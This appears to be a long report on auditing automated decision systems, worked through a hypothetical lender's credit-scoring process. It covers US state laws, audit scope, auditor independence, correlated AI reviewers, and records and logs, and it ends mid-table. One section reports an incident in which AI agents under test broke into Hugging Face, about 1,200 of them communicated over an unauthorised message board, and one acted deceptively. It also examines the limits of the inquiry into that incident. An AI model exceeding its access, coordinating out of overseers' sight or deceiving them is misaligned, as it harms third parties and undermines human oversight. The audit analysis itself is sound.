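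| Colorado SB 26-189 | The same five areas, plus insurance and essential government services | It is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of workers | The employer relies on it solely or primarily | Signed on 30 September 2026 |
| California AB 1018 | Decisions affecting access to important opportunities and services | It assists or replaces human judgement | Failed |

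*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the California and Colorado rules that start on 1 January. California's apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's law has no minimum size and includes nonprofits. The human's role in a decision matters even more for the scope of an audit. In California, a decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, software that only guides or assists a decision can be covered.

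For the lender, the difference affects the 8,000 applicants who score between 40 and 60. (This sets aside California's exemption for data that federal financial privacy law covers.) California's rules cover these decisions if the officers merely accept what the score suggests, but not if the officers meet the state's test. In the second case, an audit limited to decisions the law covers would leave out the only band in which the groups' approval rates differed. The lender cannot tell which case applies without evidence of how its officers work. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, since employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools.

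Colorado's law replaces a broader AI act, passed in 2024, that never took effect. The earlier act required organisations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that it was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the new law makes special accommodations for creditors, insurers and some health-care organisations, and voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that banks will still have to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data the AI used to deny a loan and let them correct errors.

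The state's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft presumed too readily that software had materially influenced a decision. Crenshaw also asked for at least 12 months to comply; the department had offered only to focus its early enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules.

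Early versions of California's AB 1018 would have gone further, requiring developers to evaluate their systems' performance and deployers to submit those systems to third-party audits. The Assembly passed the bill by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018*. That September its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, paused it for further talks with the governor's office and others, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025).

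AB 1018 returned in August 2026 with amendments that removed both the audit and the impact assessment requirements and tied several other duties to decisions with an adverse outcome, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) by OCBC, a business group that opposed the bill. On 30 August, the Senate made the bill ready for a final vote. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for the session's last night has no entry for it, and RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026) reports that the legislature adjourned on 1 September with no further action to come that session. The bill therefore died without a final Senate vote.

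California did enact SB 947, which is narrower. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. California also joined Connecticut and Virginia in creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes.

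### A narrow audit or a wide one

An auditor who covers all nine links of the lender's system may not have time to test any of them properly. Suppose the budget allows for checking 630 files, or 70 per link. If 10% of the files checked for one link contain a fault, the true rate for that link could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 17%, which could mean either a minor problem or a serious one. If the auditor covered only three links, with 210 files each, the same result would narrow the range to about 6% to 14%.

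Published work on wide audits suggests that vagueness is a danger. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, reviews 58 documents that treat the integration of a system's parts as central to an audit. They were screened from 4,259 documents, nearly all found in six databases searched in November 2024. Of the 58, 65.5% only conceptualised or proposed an approach and did not apply an existing one. The proposals included more than 28 different approaches, from scorecards to simulations.

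The 58 documents named 33 distinct qualities to assess, with an average of seven per document and a maximum of 18. Some were umbrella terms. In one document, "trust" covered fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security. Much of this literature is about the whole system but mainly measures the model. Technical performance was the most common quality, appearing in 69% of documents. Few documents assessed the three qualities specific to integration: whether the connections between parts work together (10.3%), whether each process has all the parts it needs (8.6%), and whether someone has clear authority over decisions (6.9%).

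These figures describe what researchers publish, which may differ from what auditors do. Firms often keep their audits private. The review excluded technical standards, which may contain some of the more settled methods, and its search ended two years ago. Still, an organisation that commissions a system-wide audit today would struggle to find a tested method to specify in the contract.

A narrow audit has a different weakness, because it can miss faults in how the parts of a system work together. The same review opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequately reviewing how it worked with the rest of the aircraft, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. An auditor who checked only whether the software met its specification could have missed both problems. A company that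 chooses the scope of its own audit also has an incentive to choose the part it expects to pass.

The best compromise is to map the whole system but fully test only a few links. Mapping the lender's nine links mostly takes interviews and documents, and costs far less than testing them. The auditor can choose which links to test by how much harm a fault there would cause and whether anyone else already checks for it. At the lender, these might be the target variable, the officers' decisions and the appeals. The report should list the other six links as untested and give the reason for leaving each one out, so that nobody can present a finding about the officers as approval of the whole system. Later audits can test the remaining links, starting with any the lender has changed since.

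## Who carries out the audit: skills, independence and time

The lender's auditor plans to map all nine links of the system and fully test three: the target variable, the loan officers' decisions and the appeals. No single expert is likely to do all of this well. A statistician can measure whether officers approve one group less often, but may not know whether default within 12 months is a sensible target for a credit model. A credit expert would know that, but might mistake a chance difference between the groups for a real one.

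### The team

Six roles cover most of the work in an audit of high-stakes decisions.

| Role | A question this person would answer at the lender |
|---|---|
| Statistician | At the same score, do the groups' approval rates differ by more than chance would explain? |
| Machine-learning engineer | Is the model in use the one the developer documented, and does it receive the right data? |
| Credit expert | Does default within 12 months tell the lender enough about a five-year loan? |
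| Lawyer | Which laws apply, and do they allow every factor the model uses? |
| Specialist in how people use software | Do officers weigh the score against other evidence, or just follow it? |
| Representative of applicants | What goes wrong for applicants, and can they use the appeal? |

At a hospital, a doctor would replace the credit expert. One person can fill two roles if they have both sets of skills.

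Companies can easily overlook the representative of applicants, since the job isn't technical. *Outsider Oversight*, which draws lessons for AI from audits in other industries, warns that internal reviews tend to put the concerns of regulators and customers first. A company that makes policing software, for example, naturally focuses more on the police who buy it than on the people they police. At the lender, a debt adviser might know that many applicants give up on appealing because the form requires documents they can't get. The lender couldn't learn this from its appeal records, which cover only the people who appealed.

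The staffing plan below is illustrative and does not come from a real audit. It gives the person-days each role might need.

| Role | Mapping and planning | Testing | Reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 4 | 16 | 5 | 25 |
| Machine-learning engineer | 4 | 13 | 3 | 20 |
| Credit expert | 4 | 36 | 5 | 45 |
| Lawyer | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Specialist in how people use software | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |
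| Representative of applicants | 5 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 24 | 89 | 22 | 135 |

Checking files takes the most time. At 20 minutes a file, a reviewer finishes 21 in a seven-hour day, so the 630 files in the budget take 30 days, which the table counts under the credit expert. If the lender paid for only 10 of those days, the audit would shrink from 135 person-days to 115. But the team would then check 70 files per link instead of 210, and its estimates of how common faults are would be much less precise.

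Reviewers also need training, because they can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. The lender's auditor could have two people check the same 50 files separately at the start and settle their disagreements before anyone checks the rest. This would add two to three days.

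### What insiders and outsiders can each do

A company's own auditors have full access before launch, and they can repeat a test every month and learn the quirks of the company's data over years. If the lender planned to raise its lower cut-off from 40 to 45, an internal auditor could estimate the effect on each group before the lender refused anyone under the new cut-off, while an outside firm that arrived a year later could only count the refusals.

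However, internal auditors depend on their employer. *Outsider Oversight* mentions reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. If an internal auditor at the lender finds that officers treat the groups differently, the auditor may have to report it to the officers' manager, and usually cannot publish the finding if the manager ignores it.

Outside auditors can more easily publish their findings and ask questions that insiders missed or avoided. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. It began measuring this only after *Gender Shades*, an audit by outside researchers, had exposed the problem in commercial products. The institute's 2019 results showed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely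 as white men to be misidentified. The institute was independent of the companies whose software it tested, so independence alone was not enough for it to ask the right question.

US bank regulators have a standard for internal review called "effective challenge". The current version is in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. Effective challenge is critical analysis of a model, from its development to its monitoring in use. Under the guidance, the people who do it need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

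Reviewers need enough standing for their findings to be acted on, and this is easy to neglect. Suppose an employee who reviews the lender's new model finds that it predicts late payment instead of failure to repay. The reviewer understands credit and had no part in building the model, but the head of lending launches it anyway. The review was independent, but it was not an effective challenge because the reviewer lacked the standing to stop the launch.

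Under the guidance, internal auditors check whether the bank's reviews of its models are rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies. They generally do not repeat the reviewers' tests.

The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes simple spreadsheet calculations and generative AI. When the agencies issued it, they withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are the bank's own losses and reporting errors, so a reviewer could follow it closely without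 ever asking how many creditworthy people the bank refused.

### Payment, selection and later employment

Paying an auditor lets a company reward a favourable report, and choosing the auditor lets it look for someone likely to write one. *Outsider Oversight* reviews studies from other industries that found both effects. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when the government paid them from a central pool than when the firms they audited paid them. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that has failed them.

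The hope of selling other services has a similar effect. Emissions testing stations with more to sell to a driver were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. Financial auditors produced lower-quality audits for clients who had signalled they might buy other services later. The best-known case is the energy company Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Many people believe that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing the client, contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

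Familiarity is harder to deal with because it also has benefits. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before, but returning auditors also understand the company better. Studies of mandatory auditor rotation have had mixed results. One found few benefits, although companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a new partner took over, which suggests that the new partners caught some errors their predecessors had missed.

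There is less evidence on later employment. *Outsider Oversight* names employment by the audited company as something that can compromise an auditor, but its review includes no study of auditors who later took such jobs. The risk is still plausible, because an auditor who hopes to work for the lender next year has much the same reason to please it as a firm that hopes to keep it as a client.

These findings come from other industries, but the problem may well be worse in AI audits, because a lenient auditor is less likely to be caught. A regulator can retest a car's exhaust to check an inspector's result, but nobody can easily retest an auditor's judgement that a lender's appeals process is adequate. Companies have also done more than choose the auditor. The hiring software company Pymetrics helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit".

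*Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. The lender has neither arrangement, but it could reduce the problem in its contract. Its board, not its lending department, could appoint the auditor, agree a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and buy nothing else from the same firm for several years.

### Laws and standards for auditors

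California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text (CalMatters, 2026, *AB 1405*). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

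Registered auditors must meet these conditions:

- They may not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee does not count as one.
- They may not evaluate their own work, including a system or control that they designed or operated for the company.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
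- Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in it.
- The team must collectively have the skills the audit needs, including specialised expertise in the subject.
- The report must disclose anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access.
- They must keep the evidence for their results for at least 10 years, and may not punish employees who report violations to the authorities.

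If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence conditions by following their profession's standards.

The law is weakest on payment, selection and later employment. A company may still choose and pay its own auditor. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them start the day after the audit ends. Registration also doesn't show that an auditor is good. *Outsider Oversight* found mixed evidence on whether even full licensing improves quality. In several studies, stricter or looser requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference. The paper found stronger evidence for training, standards and inspection of the auditors themselves.

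AB 1405 can apply to ordinary decision systems because it defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. If the lender operated in California and hired a firm to check its scoring model's controls against state discrimination law, the firm would probably have to register. It is less clear whether internal auditors and independent researchers would, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party but bans unregistered audits by any "person".

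The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status of "independent verification organisation" for auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for this status. The organisations may take market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Every year, they must report changes in their funding that bear on their independence.

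The law does not require anyone to hire such an organisation. One incentive is that a company sued over harm from its system can cite an audit to a standard identified under the law, although the audit does not settle the case. An earlier draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered much stronger protection by having courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier.

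Illinois requires audits of only a few companies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, and from 2028 those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to a fact sheet by the technology reseller Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

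The legislature wanted readers to be able to judge the auditor as well as the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written before Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, lists what the full report must contain, including the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the lead auditor's signature.

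ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements, including on impartiality, for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. These systems are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The lender's applicants would learn from such a certificate that the lender has a process for managing its models, but not whether its officers treat applicants fairly.

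| Rule | Whom it governs | Does it require an audit? | Does it reach the lender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with California law, from 2029 | No | Yes, if it hires one for this purpose |
| SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | No | Only if it chooses to hire one |
| Illinois's law | The largest developers of advanced models, and their auditors | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
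| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that certify AI management systems | No | Only if it seeks a certificate |

None of the four requires anyone to audit an ordinary decision system, as New York City's hiring law does.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Critics object that these laws regulate a profession that barely exists. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a newspaper column reprinted for accountants, argues that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405 in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. They called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits.

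The trade groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but the gaps they describe are real. If a law requires audits before competent auditors exist, companies will buy whatever audits are available, and weak audits will give false assurance. The committee considered the same letter but argued that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit and by what standards, which AB 1405 and SB 813 were meant to supply. English law, however, required financial audits before auditors had an organised profession.

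The shortage is probably less serious for ordinary decision systems than for the most advanced models. Statisticians have long measured differences between groups, and large US banks have followed guidance on checking their models since 2011. The lender could fill the six roles from existing professions, though its team would still lack an agreed procedure for working together. The auditors that Illinois needs by 2028 must judge whether a developer is controlling catastrophic risks, and very few people outside the AI companies have done that work.

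### Reviewers who miss the same faults

One response to a shortage of auditors is to use AI tools for some of the work. But an AI tool may make the same mistakes as the system it checks, and rules on money and employment do not address this problem.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a set of files. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given fault 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Often, though, a fault that one reviewer misses is one that the other is also likely to miss. With miss rates p and q and a correlation r between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is:

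pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If both miss rates are 0.1 and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 200 faults, independent reviewers would both miss 2, while these reviewers would both miss 11. At a correlation of 1, they would both miss 20, as many as one reviewer alone.

An auditor can estimate the correlation between two reviewers' misses by giving both the same 200 files with known faults. If each reviewer misses the faults in 20 files, and 11 of those files are missed by both, the correlation is 0.5.

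Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. By a standard formula from survey sampling, n reviewers with correlation r provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than 2. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites an experiment in which nine language models from seven model families judged text, and their verdicts provided only as much information as about two independent votes. Judging text differs from auditing, so the figure for auditors could be higher or lower.

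Human reviewers can share blind spots too. Two credit experts who trained at the same bank, for example, may overlook the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. The principal axis concerns who controls and pays the auditor. The substrate axis concerns how much technology, such as the underlying model, the auditor shares with the audited system. The evidence axis concerns who could have altered the records without the auditor noticing.

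| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, with outside witnesses, that reveal later changes |
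| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat | Records with technical proof of which code produced them |

The audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any axis. Suppose the lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements, and hires an outside firm that checks the summaries with the same model. The firm gets a 2 for principal because the lender pays it, a 1 for evidence because it relies on the lender's logs, and a 0 for substrate because it uses the same model. The overall grade is 0. If the model overlooks income paid in cash when it writes the summaries, it will probably overlook it again when it checks them.

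The firm could raise its substrate grade to 2 by using a different vendor's model with separate tools. A simple program that adds up the deposits would be an even better way to check the sums, and a person could read a sample of the statements to check anything the program cannot.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team that uses an AI tool from the same model family as the system, and relies on the provider's logs, would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that the system missed and that were visible in those logs. This figure is based on assumptions, not measurements of real audits. The tool catches 9.9% of what the system missed, and the team reports 60% of what the tool catches. Other values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Being an outsider isn't enough, since in the same model an internal team with different technology and secure records does better than an outside firm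 that shares the system's technology.

Two audits with an overall grade of 1 can differ greatly in how many faults they would find, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents, which act with little supervision. They think a conventional model audit is enough for software that scores applications but leaves the decision to a person. The scale is most useful to the lender when the lender's auditor relies on AI tools.

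### An outside inquiry on narrow terms

An inquiry in the summer of 2026 shows how a company can limit an independent investigation that it isn't paying for. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. The incident did not involve loans or benefits, but the report describes the terms of an outside investigation in unusual detail.

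Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, or at most 18 person-days on site. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They had seven agreed questions to answer. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the scope excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, its internal investigation and its planned fixes.

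METR took no fee but used OpenAI's models for free, and estimates that this usage was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The researchers also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

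The researchers also lacked the time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts of the agents' work, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the main model used for this, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident. They also quoted the researchers' description of an analysis that failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the delegated reading would get a 0 or 1 for substrate, however independent the three researchers were.

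Some of these readers argued that the inquiry should not count as independent, because OpenAI controlled the scope, the access and the redactions. Others replied that it was much better than only the company's account. Both points are fair. The inquiry established that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, but it could not determine whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR itself has since called for broader investigations into the causes of such incidents, and these investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

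The lender's auditor can avoid some of these limits by negotiating before the work begins. The contract could let the auditor add questions that arise from the evidence, extend the work if records arrive late, and publish a list of anything the lender refused to provide. It could also let the lender remove personal data and trade secrets from the report. Someone outside the company would settle any dispute about what qualifies.

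## Documents, logs and interviews the outside expert needs

A published list of what the lender refused to provide is useful only if the auditor asked for each item by name. A request for "all relevant documents" lets the lender decide what is relevant, and the auditor then can't tell whether a missing document was refused or overlooked.

### The request list

| Item | Question it answers | What its absence suggests |
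|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Which decisions did the developer design the system for? | The lender may use it in a way that nobody tested |
| Choice of target | Why predict default within 12 months, and what else did the developer consider? | Someone may have picked whatever was easiest to measure |
| Origin and labelling of data | Whose records trained the model, and who decided which loans counted as defaults? | Nobody may have checked that those borrowers resemble today's applicants |
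| Versions and change history | Which model scored an applicant on a given day? | The lender can't reproduce past decisions |
| Threshold decisions | Who set the cut-offs at 40 and 60, and on what evidence? | The cut-offs may be guesses, or left over from an older model |
| Internal tests, including failed ones | What faults did the developer find, and what did it do about them? | The developer tested little, or is showing only its successes |
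| Decision logs | What did the software and the officer do in each case? | The auditor will have to rely on staff's memories |
| Overrides | When do staff depart from the software's result, and for which applicants? | Staff may follow the software without thinking, or depart from it unrecorded |
| Complaints and appeals | What goes wrong for applicants, and how often do they win? | Applicants may not know that they can object |
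| Incidents | What has failed, for how long, and how many people did it affect? | The lender may have no means of noticing failures |
| Contracts with suppliers | Who must supply information and correct faults? | The lender may have no right to inspect what it bought |

A record may be missing for an innocent reason. Two managers at a small lender, for example, might have agreed the cut-offs aloud and not written them down. The auditor should find out whether the lender never created the record, lost it or is withholding it, and say which in the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as they do in other fields, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. It also recommends a fair process for settling disagreements.

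Companies are least likely to volunteer failed tests. Suppose the developer tried 14 versions of the model and numbered its test reports, but the auditor receives only numbers 3, 9 and 14. The other 11 probably exist, and one of them might describe a version that narrowed the gap between the groups with little loss of accuracy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives a longer list of more than 30 kinds of non-public material that an auditor might request from a frontier AI company. Most of the items about people and procedures also suit an ordinary lender, but several of the technical ones do not.

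| Material on the list | Does it carry over to the lender? |
|---|---|
| Board minutes, approval emails, escalation threads, earlier compliance reviews | Yes. They may show who accepted a risk and when |
| Test results with their methods and data, system logs, earlier model versions | Yes |
| Walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a task from start to finish | Yes. The auditor can watch an officer handle an application |
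| Complaints, and letters from regulators or researchers | Yes |
| Signed statements by management | Yes, but they are weak evidence without other records |
| Records of all computing power used | No. Their purpose is to reveal undisclosed training of large models, and a scoring model needs little computing power |
| Versions of the model without its safeguards | No, unless the lender also uses a language model |
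| Rules that route requests between models | Only if the lender scores some applicants with a different model |

### How a company builds the file as it works

An outside auditor who arrives after launch depends on records the developers kept while building the system. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for creating those records during development. A company's own auditors work through the procedure's five stages before launch.

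| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | The product team's requirements and statement of principles; an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part, and interview them | A list of the people involved, a map of the system and its development, interview notes, a review of existing records |
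| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | A checklist, model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on fixes with the engineers | A final risk analysis, a plan for fixes, a design history file and a summary report |

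A model card describes how developers built a model, what they intended it for and how it performs for different groups. A datasheet does the same for a dataset, including how its makers collected it.

In the mapping stage, the auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering. They list how each part could fail and what would follow, then use the list to decide what to test. For the lender, they might note that after two banks merge, the model could receive customers' credit history as zero and refuse creditworthy people. They would then run the model on records from merged banks and update the analysis with the results.

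US law requires makers of medical devices to document each stage of a design and keep the evidence in a design history file. Raji and colleagues want a similar file for algorithms, one that points to the documents from every earlier stage, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. With such a file, an outside auditor could trace the lender's 12-month target to the meeting where it was chosen.

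Two invented projects illustrate the procedure. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The mapping stage shows that this seemingly harmless product could exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. According to the datasheet, about 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger. The company could fix these problems by using more varied data and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The second project is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The audit might lead the company to cancel this project.

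### The AI Act's technical documentation

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to compile a similar file. Verma and colleagues trace the duty to Articles 11 and 18, on technical documentation, and Article 12, on logs. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. The table compares the annex, as adopted in 2024, with the auditor's request list.

| Requested item | Does Annex IV require it? |
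|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Yes |
| Choice of target | Yes: what the system optimises for, and the reasons for the main design choices |
| Origin and labelling of data | Yes, including how the provider selected and cleaned the data |
| Versions and change history | Yes, for changes the provider makes |
| Threshold decisions | Only those that the provider makes |
| Internal tests | Yes: test logs, and all test reports with dates and signatures |
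| Decision logs | No; other articles deal with logs |
| Overrides | No, only the measures that allow people to oversee the system |
| Complaints and appeals | No |
| Incidents | No, only the plan for monitoring the system after launch |
| Contracts with suppliers | No, only how the provider used other companies' tools or models |

Annex IV therefore covers how the provider built the system but includes little about how a deployer uses it. An auditor with the complete Annex IV file on the lender's model would still know nothing about the officers' decisions. The provider keeps the file for national authorities and does not have to give it to customers. A lender that bought its model would be entitled to instructions for use, which are much less detailed.

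The first European standard written for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems, the procedures a provider uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, explains that the standard covers documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and links it especially to Article 17 of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, when the EU published a decision on it in its Official Journal. It is now a harmonised standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, which means authorities will presume that a provider who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. For EN 18286, those requirements concern having a sound process for producing documents,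 so a provider could follow the process and still give a poor reason for its choice of target.

Logging standards have taken longer. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European one was open for comment. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has sections on what counts as an event and how to identify the events a system should log.

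### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose the lender refused an applicant in March 2026 and the auditor examines the case a year later. To establish what happened, the auditor needs a log entry like this one:

| Field | Example | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Application number and time | 10482; 9 March 2026, 10:04 | Which decision this is |
| Every input, as the model received it | Annual income 34,800; debt 11,400; and so on | Whether the data were right on the day |
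| Source of each input and time of retrieval | Credit agency file, 9 March, 10:02 | Where an error came from |
| Versions of the model and of the code that prepares its data | Model 3.2; code 1.9 | Whether the score is reproducible |
| Score, and cut-offs in force | 47; 40 and 60 | Why the case went to an officer |
| What the officer saw | Score, two bank statements | What the officer could have known |
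| Officer's identity, decision, time and reason | Officer 17; refused 11 March, 15:20; income not verified | Whether the officer treats similar cases alike |
| Notice | Full text, sent 12 March | Whether the applicant got the true reason |
| Later events | Appeal on 20 March, rejected on 2 April by officer 17 | Whether someone new reviewed the case |

The last row reveals a fault, because the officer who refused the loan also rejected the appeal.

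The lender must store the inputs and version numbers because both change. If the auditor runs model 3.2 on the stored inputs, the score is 47 again. If the auditor uses the applicant's current credit file instead, the score might be 61 because the applicant has since paid off a debt, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the applicant had qualified for automatic approval. Running the current model on the stored inputs might give 44. If the lender uses a language model to summarise bank statements, it should also store each summary, since the model may write a different one next time.

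The auditor can test the logs by drawing 50 applications at random and trying to reproduce each score. The sample should come from the register of applications received, because a sample drawn from the log can't include applications that were never logged. If six scores can't be reproduced, the failure rate is 12% in the sample and plausibly between about 6% and 24% across all applications.

The lender must also keep logs long enough for use in an audit or a complaint. The AI Act generally requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, while financial services law governs how banks keep theirs. A deployer outside banking that deleted its logs after six months could comply with the Act and still be unable to reconstruct a decision from a year ago.

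### Interviews

In interviews, people can explain why they made the choices shown in the records. Raji and colleagues recommend semi-structured interviews, in which the auditor prepares questions but follows up on unexpected answers. They also advise against yes/no questions in audit checklists, and the same advice suits interviews, because few officers would answer "no" to a question like "Do you consider evidence other than the score?"

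| Whom to ask | What to ask | Where to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
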